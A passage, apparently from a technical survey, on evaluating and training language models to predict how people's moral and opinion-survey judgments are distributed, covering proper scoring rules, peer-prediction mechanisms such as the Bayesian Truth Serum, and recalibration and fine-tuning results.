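| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.150 |
| 80% and 50% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.175 |
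| 30% and 90% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.510 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated in the pooled sense but gives both questions the same prediction. Its Brier score is worse than that of the third model, whose predictions are wrong on both questions but distinguish between them. The last model has its predictions the wrong way round. Its resolution still equals the perfect model's, because resolution measures only whether different predictions go with different frequencies, and its error appears entirely under reliability.

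With moral questions, though, this split depends on an arbitrary choice of wording. Suppose the researcher changes the second question from "Is it wrong?" to "Is it acceptable?" The share who answer yes goes from 30% to 70%, and the first model's prediction goes from 60% to 40%. The model is still forecasting the same opinions, so its Brier score stays the same. But its reliability term rises from 0 to 0.09, so the model no longer looks perfectly calibrated.

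Mimori and colleagues use a different split, which suits surveys better because it separates out disagreement on each question. The loss is the sum of calibration loss (the same as reliability), grouping loss and irreducible loss. With the original wording, the first model has no calibration loss, a grouping loss of 0.09 and an irreducible loss of 0.15. After the rewording, the 0.09 moves from grouping loss to calibration loss. The sum of calibration loss and grouping loss stays the same, and it equals the average squared error between the predicted and true shares. Distributional calibration requires this error to be zero. With at least two answers per question, the correction for few raters estimates it without grouping the predictions.

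### Which score to use

Log loss and the Brier score are both safe choices for training, whether the data consist of individual votes or shares. Log loss is more natural for a language model, which already learns to predict text by minimising it. The Brier score is bounded, which keeps a few unexpected answers from dominating the total and makes it convenient as a reward in reinforcement learning. For ordered answers, the ranked probability score is a better fit. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are unsuitable for training against single votes, because a model that minimised either one perfectly would put all its probability on one answer.

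To rank models, researchers should score them on the same questions and answers, with a strictly proper rule chosen in advance. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend distances that are k-proper for every k because it can be hard to tell whether a sample is large enough for the others. If rare opinions matter, log loss is worth reporting alongside the Brier score, with the minimum probability stated. It also helps to include a measure that none of the models were trained on. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares a model trained on full label distributions with others trained on single labels. KL divergence favours the first model, which was trained to minimise it on other items. The paper therefore adds the squared error between predicted and human shares, and argues that no single metric should take priority everywhere.

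Most readers of a report will find an error in percentage points easiest to understand. On yes-or-no questions, the square root of the average corrected squared error gives this, so an average of 0.0025 means a typical error of 5 points. Where every question has at least about 100 answers, total variation distance is also a good choice. As Baan and colleagues point out, it equals the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of answers. A distance of 0.12 on a five-point scale means that the total predicted share for any combination of answers, such as 4 and 5, is off by at most 12 points.

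Either figure needs a baseline, such as the error from predicting equal shares. Many researchers combine the figure and its baseline into a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 matches the baseline. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible with many independent forecasts. This problem arises when the baseline's score depends on how people answered, as it does if the baseline is the average answer in the sample. Equal shares avoid this under the Brier score, because a forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25 whichever answer a respondent gives.

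## Rewarding honest answers that cannot be checked

Proper scoring rules reward forecasters for honesty, but the people who answer the survey have no such incentive. Someone who says that reading a partner's messages is wrong may believe it, want to sound decent, or be clicking through to collect a fee. Attention checks catch some of the people who click through, but there is no answer key for identifying lies.

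A model that perfectly predicts the results of such a survey also reproduces its insincere answers. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. People whose money was at stake gave 44%, while people answering hypothetically said 77%. A model that predicted the hypothetical figure exactly would overestimate real donations by 33 percentage points.

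Even a small chance of checking would solve the problem. A researcher who wants honest opinions on whether ten studies will replicate can announce that she will rerun one of them and pay respondents by a proper scoring rule. Nobody can check whether the act in the messages question was wrong, so the mechanisms in this section compare respondents' answers with one another. This turns the survey into a game in which each respondent's best answer depends on what the others do. At most, such a mechanism can make honesty a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest.

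### Paying people to agree

One invented case is enough to compare most of the mechanisms. Suppose everyone starts out believing that the share of adults who see nothing wrong in reading the messages is either 10% or 40%, with equal probability. Each person then treats their own opinion as evidence about that share. A person is four times as likely to think the act isn't wrong in the 40% case as in the 10% case, so someone who thinks this gives the 40% case a probability of 80% and expects 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of other people to agree. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks the act is wrong gives the 40% case a probability of 40% and expects 22% of other people to answer "not wrong".

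The simplest mechanism, output agreement, rewards two people if they give the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 for a game in which two players saw the same image and scored when their labels matched. It produced labels cheaply, but it discourages people from reporting what only they know. In Lehmann's example, a player recognises an Iberian lynx but thinks the other player probably won't, so "lynx" is more likely to match.

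On the messages question, a respondent who sees nothing wrong has a 34% chance of a match if they say so and a 66% chance if they lie. If everyone reasons like this, the survey will show 100% condemning the act, even if 40% don't. Output agreement elicits honest answers only from people who think they are in the majority. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, so some of the minority would answer honestly because they wrongly think they are in the majority.

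### Paying for closeness to a group's estimate

When people report numbers instead of choosing an answer, an organiser can score each report against the average of everyone's reports. This method, called proxy scoring, works because a group's average is usually more accurate than a typical member's estimate. A respondent who expects the average to be close to the truth has good reason to report their own best estimate.

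In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a version for questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into separate groups, and pays each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Someone who has read an obscure but important article might leave it out of their forecast, because the other group may not have seen it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large groups. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

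Laziness is harder to prevent. In an example from the same paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if their forecasts of pandemic deaths match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, because anyone who departs from the shared answer loses the prize. Only the last is still an equilibrium if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling and expect such modelling to lead all three to the same figure.

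Reciprocal scoring doesn't transfer easily to the question of whether an act is wrong. Karger and colleagues choose forecasters by their record on questions with known outcomes, and nobody has such a record in ethics. Two panels from the same culture could also agree closely because they share a prejudice. The method is better suited to predicting what share of people would condemn the act after long reflection. That share is a matter of fact, though nobody can observe it, and people who forecast ordinary surveys well might be better at estimating it.

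### Scoring the belief behind an answer

Output agreement fails because it ignores how common people expected each answer to be. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) fixed this in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with a method they called peer prediction, a name that now covers the whole family of mechanisms. The respondent gives only an answer. The organiser works out what someone with that opinion should expect another person to say, then uses a proper scoring rule to score that expectation against another respondent's answer.

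In the invented case, the organiser converts the answer "not wrong" into a forecast that another person has a 34% chance of saying the same, and the answer "wrong" into a forecast of 22%. A respondent who sees nothing wrong really does believe the figure is 34%, so the honest answer gives them the forecast they would have chosen for themselves. Using the log score, where higher is better:

honest answer: 0.34 ln 0.34 + 0.66 ln 0.66 = −0.641

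lie: 0.34 ln 0.22 + 0.66 ln 0.78 = −0.679

The gap is small, but the organiser can multiply it. At $100 a point, honesty is worth almost $4 to this respondent, and adding a flat payment can keep the total from going negative. Miller and colleagues point out that a large enough multiplier can compensate for the effort of forming an opinion or outweigh a respondent's other reasons for giving a particular answer. Here, those reasons would include the wish to look respectable.

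However, the conversion requires the organiser to know what respondents believed beforehand, in this case that 10% and 40% were equally likely. Miller and colleagues had product ratings in mind, where a website can estimate these beliefs from thousands of earlier reviews, but a new moral question has no earlier answers to estimate them from.

Respondents must also have no useful information that the organiser has not accounted for. Miller and colleagues discuss the "Yes Man", an employee who has an opinion about a proposal and a hunch about what the boss will think of it. If the employee is scored against the boss's answer, no scoring rule can extract the opinion alone.

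### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published a mechanism that doesn't require the organiser to know anyone's starting beliefs. The Bayesian Truth Serum, or BTS, asks each respondent two questions: what they think, and what share of people they expect to give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, who use BTS to train language models, write the score as the sum of two parts:

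information score = ln(share who gave your answer ÷ average prediction for that answer)

prediction score = α × sum over answers of actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

The average is a geometric mean, so predictions of 10% and 40% average to √(0.1 × 0.4) = 20%, not 25%. The weight α is a positive number that the organiser chooses.

Suppose 60% of respondents answer "wrong" and 40% answer "not wrong", while the geometric means of their predictions were 70% and 25%. (Geometric means of percentages usually add up to a little less than 100%.) Everyone who answered "not wrong" gets an information score of ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, and everyone who answered "wrong" gets ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70) = −0.15. The minority answer scores higher because more people gave it than respondents had predicted. If only 20% had answered "not wrong", with the same 25% prediction, that answer would have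 scored −0.22 despite being rarer.

The prediction score is an ordinary proper score, because the actual shares are available to check it against. It is minus α times the KL divergence between the actual and predicted shares, so a perfect prediction scores zero. With α = 1, someone who predicted 25% "not wrong" and 75% "wrong" gets:

0.40 ln(0.25 ÷ 0.40) + 0.60 ln(0.75 ÷ 0.60) = −0.054

Their total is therefore about 0.42 if they answered "not wrong" and −0.21 if they answered "wrong".

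As with log loss, the organiser has to set a minimum prediction, because a single 0% makes the geometric mean zero and the information score for that answer infinite.

### Why a Bayesian does best by being honest

This score favours honesty even if respondents try to guess which answer will be surprisingly common, because without other information their best guess is their own opinion. A person who thinks the act isn't wrong expects 34% of people to agree, and knows that those who condemn it expect only 22% to hold that view. They therefore think other people, on average, underestimate how common their own opinion is. Someone who condemns the act likewise thinks others underestimate how many people condemn it.

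The invented case shows how large the incentive is. With many honest respondents and a true share of 40%, the average predictions will be about 26% for "not wrong" and 73% for "wrong". The information scores are then 0.42 for "not wrong" and −0.20 for "wrong". If the true share is 10%, they are −0.83 and 0.16. Weighting these scores by the probability each person gives to the two cases produces the following expected scores.

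| Respondent's real opinion | Score for answering "not wrong" | Score for answering "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Not wrong | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Wrong | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Honesty is better in both rows, and the organiser never needed to know about the 10% and 40%.

The result depends on everyone starting from the same beliefs about how opinion might be distributed (a common prior), and on people with the same opinion drawing the same conclusion from holding it. The group must also be so large that one answer hardly changes the shares, and respondents must not coordinate. Lehmann reports that respondents in public datasets often start from very different beliefs. This could happen on the messages question, because a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old who both answer "wrong" probably picture different people when they estimate how many agree.

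BTS also requires a person's own opinion to be their only private evidence about what others think. Suppose a pollster has seen an earlier survey and knows that 40% will answer "not wrong" but that people predict only 25% will. She scores 0.47 by answering "not wrong", whatever she thinks about reading a partner's messages, so BTS rewards her for choosing the answer people underestimate instead of giving her opinion.

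### Smaller groups, many questions and markets

BTS compares predictions with the share of the whole group that gave each answer, so it works badly with only a few people. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a version in 2012 that works with three respondents on questions with two possible answers, and Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings extended the guarantee to more answers a year later. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) analyses a related mechanism that pairs respondents at random and compares their predictions only if they gave the same answer. People who share an opinion should make the same prediction, so a large difference suggests that one of them lied about their opinion. Honesty is a strict equilibrium in this mechanism, meaning that anyone who lies while everyone else is honest expects a lower reward.

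Other mechanisms use many questions instead of a prediction. One, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced in 2013, rewards two people for how often their answers to the same question match, minus how often their answers to different questions match. If both answer "wrong" to everything, both rates are 100% and they earn nothing.

In a Bayesian market, respondents trade an asset that will be worth one cent for every percentage point of respondents who buy it. People who see nothing wrong in reading the messages are meant to buy it. Suppose the price in the invented case is 28 cents. Someone who sees nothing wrong expects the asset to be worth 34 cents and buys, while someone who condemns the act expects 22 cents and sells. The trade reveals each respondent's opinion, and respondents don't need to understand logarithms to take part.

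In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market to produce a single well-informed forecast as well as honest reports. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, and the final forecast takes the place of the missing outcome. The market pays earlier participants according to how much closer their forecast is to the final one than the previous forecast was. The last few get a flat fee, since they are too close to the end for the final forecast to be an independent check on theirs. Earlier participants who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing, even if everyone does it.

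The proof assumes that a true outcome exists and that participants' pieces of evidence are independent of one another given that outcome. These assumptions are plausible for the effect of a health policy but, as with vote shares, not for whether an act is wrong.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Honesty is rarely the only equilibrium. Suppose all respondents answer "wrong" to the messages question without reading it and predict that 100% will answer "wrong". Under BTS, their information scores are ln(1 ÷ 1) = 0, and their prediction scores are also zero. Theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the answers contain no information about anyone's opinion.

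Whether honest respondents earn more than this depends on α. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates Prelec's theorem that the average information score is higher under honesty than in any other equilibrium. In the 60/40 example, the honest average is 0.4 × 0.47 − 0.6 × 0.15, or about 0.10. But with α = 1, as Mytsyk and colleagues note, the scores in a group always add up to zero, because the prediction scores cancel the gain. An honest group then earns the same average score as one that never read the question. With α = 0.5, the honest group keeps half the gain, about 0.05 per person, which is a small advantage for people who would have to think to get it.

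A more serious problem is that respondents can coordinate on an easily seen cue, and subtracting agreement across different questions doesn't prevent it. In a survey where 60% of people condemn half the acts and 40% condemn the other half, two honest respondents agree on the same question 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and across different questions 50% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.02. If they instead both answer "wrong" whenever the question mentions a phone, which half the questions do, and "not wrong" otherwise, they always agree on the same question and agree across different questions 50% of the time. They then earn 0.50, or 25 times as much. The proofs that honesty earns the most assume that respondents have only their opinions to go on, but real respondents can also all see the wording of the questions.

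Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game for many rounds, with the possible earnings on display. Lehmann recounts that the workers soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more. A comparison group on a flat fee was more truthful. The experiment shows that a payment scheme designed to reward honesty can produce less honest answers than a flat fee, but it was close to a worst case. Players could learn over many rounds, and telling the truth took no effort, so they didn't need an incentive to do it. Collusion would be harder in a one-off survey of strangers.

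### Experiments with human respondents

Karger and colleagues ran the largest test of reciprocal scoring. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. For each quantity, participants gave a middle estimate and four other values marking out a range. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first group, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. In the control group, five winners would be drawn at random.

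The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better. All the medians are below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised the mean.

| Incentive | Participants | Error of middle estimate | Error over all five values | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
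| Random prize | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |

On the middle estimate, the reciprocal group did as well as people scored against the truth, and both did clearly better than the control group. Over all five values, the reciprocal group was somewhat worse (p = 0.03). But that measure is poor because it adds up the squared distances between each value and the outcome, so an unsure forecaster can lower the expected total by pretending to be sure and giving the same number five times.

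Lehmann objects that this wasn't quite reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting a separate panel of experts and not one another. They had good reason to expect the experts to be close to the truth, and the experts were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, which linked the exercise to what actually happened. A moral survey has no such panel. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' estimates were similar, but nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't adopt, so the agreement can't show that the estimates were accurate.

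Another weakness of most BTS experiments is that researchers just tell respondents that honesty will maximise their earnings, because the formula is hard to explain. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it would work equally well with no mechanism behind it, as long as people believed the claim.

Telling people that the scoring rewards honesty often works. In the donation experiment, hypothetical answers fell from 77% to 47% when Weaver and Prelec made this claim, close to the 44% that people gave with real money. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a smaller effect when students voted on whether to fund a public good. In a hypothetical vote 81% voted yes, compared with 66% when students were also told the claim and 40% when real money was involved. The claim worked no better than warning students about the bias beforehand. Frank and colleagues (2017) paid people extra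 for reporting heads on a coin toss. The claim reduced false reports, and showing people their BTS scores as they went along added little.

Researchers also can't guarantee the claim that honesty maximises expected earnings. It is true only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold, and Lehmann cites at least one study in which it was false. Respondents who discover that the claim can be false may stop believing what researchers tell them.

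Weaver and Prelec provide better evidence for the mechanism itself. They asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. In one experiment, they said nothing about honesty and only showed respondents their BTS scores after each answer. Respondents claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the scores.

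Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) went further and explained the payments in full. They tested peer betting, a close relative of the Bayesian market, on a task where participants guessed which of two boxes was correct and could do extra unpaid work to get clues. People betting on one another's answers did more of this work than people paid a flat fee, but less than people betting on the truth. In a second study, peer betting increased how often people admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10%. A moral survey needs this kind of admission, although a higher rate doesn't prove that the answers were more honest. Participants said they understood peer betting less well than the ordinary survey, and a separate study found that a Bayesian market had no effect on truthful reporting.

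After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann calls the evidence for their effectiveness "sparse and weak" and advises against using them in science, policy or business yet. The main reason is that they are complex, and an incentive can't influence people who don't understand it. For a survey about the messages question, anonymity and a clear question probably still work better than a truth serum. The second BTS question may be worth asking anyway, because the answers show how well people can predict the shares that the model is meant to predict.

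### Surprisingly popular answers

Researchers can also use the same two questions to try to find the correct answer when the majority is wrong. In 2017 Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share of responses exceeds its predicted share by the most.

Suppose 65% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they predict that 75% will. "No" gets 35% against a prediction of 25%, so the rule selects "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also expect most others to choose the more famous city, so they predict many yes answers. People who don't know it have no reason to expect much disagreement. Both groups therefore overestimate the yes vote.

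Prelec and his co-authors found that the rule made fewer errors than majority voting on questions with known answers, including state capitals and medical diagnoses. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* also lists projects on chess, artistic judgments and political forecasts. The results are mixed. When Lee and colleagues (2018) used the two questions to forecast American football games, even respondents who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

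In the question about reading a partner's messages, 40% of people answered "not wrong", against a prediction of 25%, so under the rule the correct answer would be "not wrong". If people had predicted 50% instead, the correct answer would be "wrong", even though their beliefs about one another would have changed and their opinions of the act would not.

In the Philadelphia case, those beliefs are informative because the minority knows something that the majority doesn't. But a minority can know it is a minority without knowing anything else special. In the survey where 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat, "flat" would have been the surprisingly popular answer if respondents had predicted 92% for "round", 3% for "flat" and 5% for "not sure". We can recognize that failure because we know the Earth's shape, but we can't check the rule's answer to a moral question in the same way, so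 we can't use its record on state capitals to estimate how often it would be right. An unexpectedly common moral view might belong to people who have thought harder than others, or to people who have kept quiet because they were ashamed of it.

At best, these mechanisms reveal what respondents sincerely think about a moral question. That would make the distribution of human judgments a better target for a model to predict, but those judgments could still be wrong.

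## Training a model to predict the spread of human judgment

Researchers can use people's answers to train a model as well as to test one. The right method depends mostly on the data they have. With only a few survey results, they can adjust a finished model's predictions. With thousands of full distributions of answers, they can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on examples of one task. If each question has only one vote, they can still train the model using a proper scoring rule.

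### Recalibrating a finished model

Temperature scaling is the simplest fix because it fits only one number. Suppose a model assigns 95% to "wrong" on both the messages question, where the true share is 60%, and a question about opening a partner's bank statements, where the true share is 90%. Matching the true share takes a temperature of about 7.3 on the first question and about 1.3 on the second. A single temperature would still give both questions the same prediction, so the best it can do is 75% on both.

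Majority labels make the result worse. Both questions are then labeled "wrong", and the fit keeps improving as the prediction approaches 100%. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that majority labels make the temperature too low whenever the model's confidence in the majority answer exceeds the share of annotators who chose it.

Their alternatives differ in the data required. With full distributions, they fit the temperature by log loss against the annotators' shares. With one vote per item, they fit the temperature to that vote, which works because log loss is proper on single votes. If only majority labels exist, they take the average probability the model gives to answers other than the majority one and spread it evenly over all the answers, including the majority one. For a model that gives the majority answer 80% on average, the target for every three-answer item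 becomes about 87%, 7% and 7%. Their most flexible method computes each answer's new score as a weighted combination of all the old scores.

The table gives results for RoBERTa on the ChaosNLI language puzzles. ECE here compares the model's top answer with randomly drawn annotators' answers.

| Method | Labels used | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | none | 27.8% | 1.384 |
| Temperature scaling | majority | 10.6% | 0.886 |
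| Temperature scaling, smoothed labels | majority | 4.2% | 0.873 |
| Temperature scaling | one vote per item | 2.8% | 0.862 |
| Temperature scaling | full shares | 3.2% | 0.862 |
| Weighted combination | full shares | 2.6% | 0.839 |

Fitting to one vote per item worked as well as fitting to the full vote shares. When Tao and colleagues fitted the weighted combination to majority labels instead, its ECE was 11.6%, so the choice of labels mattered far more than the combination's flexibility. But errors on different items can cancel in ECE. Log loss, where they can't cancel, improved much less after ordinary temperature scaling. Some of the remaining log loss comes from disagreement among annotators.

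Changing the temperature also can't reorder the answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian et al., 2024) asked models which of two actions was less ethical: posting amateur work on a piano forum, or being angry with a boyfriend for his lack of trust. Mistral-7B gave the piano post about 95%, while 80% of the human annotators chose the anger. Even a very high temperature would only bring Mistral to 50/50.

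### Correcting stated percentages

A researcher who can't see a model's raw scores can still correct the percentages it outputs. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* fits a regression that predicts the human percentage for an answer from the model's percentage, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Such a regression might turn 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% into 40%, 25%, 25% and 15%, which rescale to 38%, 24%, 24% and 14%.

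The correction improved the match in about 95% of settings across 15 models, three surveys and three ways of collecting predictions. One to ten example distributions were usually enough. Poor predictions improved the most. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, distributions built from repeated answers rose from 64.0 to 84.6 on average across five main models, while verbalized predictions rose from 80.1 to 85.1. Verbalized predictions from Claude 3.5 on American opinion questions stayed at 91.7. Scores fell for some groups. On questions about science and health, the average score rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe.

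Part of this improvement probably does not come from knowledge of opinion. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 main combinations of model and collection method ended with the same score, 80.3. Three models also had identical corrected scores for high-income, middle-income and low-income respondents. The most likely explanation is that the regression had learned to ignore the models' predictions and give every answer an equal share. Equal shares are easy to learn from a few examples and score better than a model that puts everything on one answer. But they predict 50% for the messages question and every other yes-or-no question. Anyone who tries this method should compare the corrected predictions with equal shares.

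### Fine-tuning on full distributions

Fine-tuning can teach a model which questions divide people. In the usual set-up, the prompt names a group and includes a survey question with lettered answers, and the model's probabilities for the letters are its prediction. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is log loss averaged over the respondents.

If the model gives 95% to "wrong" on the messages question, the loss is 1.23, compared with 0.673 if it gives the true share of 60%. Each training step changes an answer's raw score in proportion to the human share minus the model's probability. Here it lowers the score for "wrong" and raises the score for "not wrong" by equal amounts, and it stops changing them once the model reaches 60/40. Some researchers minimise KL divergence instead, which has the same effect.

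Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built the SubPOP dataset for this purpose in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*. It has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 answer distributions for groups of Americans. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew surveys, and the 133 test questions come from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The team also tested on OpinionQA, leaving its survey waves out of the training data. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for two of the four models, with the best of the prompts the team tried.

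| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report the reduction on OpinionQA as 32–46% against the best baseline, although the averages in their results give 32–40%. A fine-tuned model clearly beat a model ten times its size that had not been fine-tuned. They also tested a method that combines models trained on different communities' texts. It picked the most popular answer more often than prompting did, but its distributions were further from the survey (a distance of 0.285) than a uniform distribution was.

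More training data kept improving the predictions, with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set gave 72–78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 25 times as much data would bring one of their models to a distance of 0.07, still more than twice the distance between samples of people.

It is less clear that fine-tuning would help the strongest models. In the regression study, Claude 3.5, with no training on surveys, gave percentages about 0.08 away from human answers on a small selection of OpinionQA questions. The fine-tuned Llama was tested on different questions, so this doesn't show that Claude would do better. But Imam's specially trained model also did worse than two general-purpose Claude models on new questions.

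### New groups and new countries

SubPOP's training data include no age groups, yet fine-tuning lowered Llama-2-7B's error for people aged 18 to 29 from 0.185 to 0.096. Suh and colleagues found that the training closed about 45% of the gap between the prompting error and the human floor for the unseen age groups, and 47% for the groups in the training data.

To check that the model was using the group's name, they also put one education level in the prompt and compared the prediction with the real answers of people at another level. The fine-tuned model's error grew as the two levels moved further apart, as disagreement between real people does, even though the model was trained on only two of the six levels. The original model's error didn't follow this pattern.

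In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of this with the World Values Survey. They trained on 46 countries and tested on others, including eight in Africa. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. The table shows the similarity between predicted and real distributions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

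| Test | Before training | After training, random country | After training, correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

The model kept most of its improvement even when the prompt named the wrong country, so it had mainly learned how people's answers to survey questions tend to spread out, and much less about how countries differ. It also did worse on new questions than on new countries. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the score for African countries on familiar questions fell from 0.881 to 0.820, so some of what the model learned depended on the order of the answers.

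The training carried over to a separate Pew survey, where similarity rose from 0.617 to 0.767. Cao and colleagues still advise against using such models to simulate surveys today.

### When some people have already answered

A researcher who already has a small sample of answers to a question can use that sample to estimate the full distribution instead of training a model. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) compares the two approaches on five surveys. The small samples had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full surveys. After ordinary fine-tuning on those samples, Qwen3-4B's predictions were closer to the full surveys, at 0.121, but Llama-3-8B's were slightly farther away, at 0.139.

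Huang and colleagues add a second training stage that focuses on differences between groups. They take pairs of groups that differ in one trait, such as rural and urban people of the same age and sex, and estimate how answers shift between them, pooling many such pairs to make the estimate more stable. They then apply the shift to the prediction for one group and use the result as a training target for the other, smaller group, which has too few answers of its own to be reliable. This reduced the error to 0.106 and 0.113, and cut the number of real answers needed for a given accuracy by 53–69%.

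The method assumes that a trait has the same effect regardless of the person's other traits. On the messages question, that assumption would fail if age mattered among married people but not among single people. Survey statisticians have regression models that pool information across small groups. Huang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include such a model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain requires a language model.

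### Side effects of fine-tuning

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on OpinionQA. Fine-tuning reduced its average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on test questions, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the survey results in advance.

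Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time. Training on nearly every topic improved predictions on every other, with some of the largest gains between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell in almost all the topics Jo plotted. Jo suspects that training the model to spread its probability over the answer letters made it less sure which letter to choose on questions with one right answer.

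Another version was trained on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered prompts such as "name something people read". The answers are words, so the model has to predict them piece by piece. Jo gave an opening piece such as "um" the combined survey share of all the answers that begin with it, then divided that share among the possible continuations. The average total variation distance on test questions fell by 7 points to 0.67, which is still poor. MMLU scores rose this time, but the model lost some of its creative ability. It cut off about one in three short stories, and when asked for a joke, it gave the setup without the punchline.

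The likely cause is that the training taught the model to stop after a word or two. A larger model might be less affected, as might one trained on ordinary conversations alongside the survey data. A developer can also keep the forecasting model separate from the assistant so that the side effects never reach users.

### Fine-tuning on moral dilemmas

In 2024, Senthilkumar and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on Scruples, the collection of everyday moral judgments. Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it is closer to the messages question than the opinion-survey studies are. The table gives the log loss for choosing the less ethical of two actions.

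| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.732 | 0.699 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.743 | 0.684 |

A forecast of 50% for every pair has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, whatever people answer. After training, two of the three models were still slightly worse than that. On the longer anecdotes, all three did better than 0.693, and Llama's loss fell from 0.853 to 0.601. Senthilkumar and colleagues report that much smaller BERT and RoBERTa models from the original 2021 Scruples project still had lower log losses.

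### A reward for each vote

The methods so far train the probabilities of answer letters, and they also work with single votes. If one person answered "wrong", the trainer can directly apply log loss to that answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the label is known, training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the noise from sampling the model's outputs.

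Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the model writes its prediction as a number, perhaps after some reasoning. The trainer then has the model write several replies, scores each one, and makes the better replies more likely. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, did this with models that predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. If p is the stated probability that reply B is better, and y is 1 when the voter chose B and 0 otherwise, then:

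Brier reward = 1 − (p − y)²

log reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

For the log reward, Li and colleagues keep p between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that one surprising vote can't produce an infinite penalty. A reply with no readable number gets the minimum reward.

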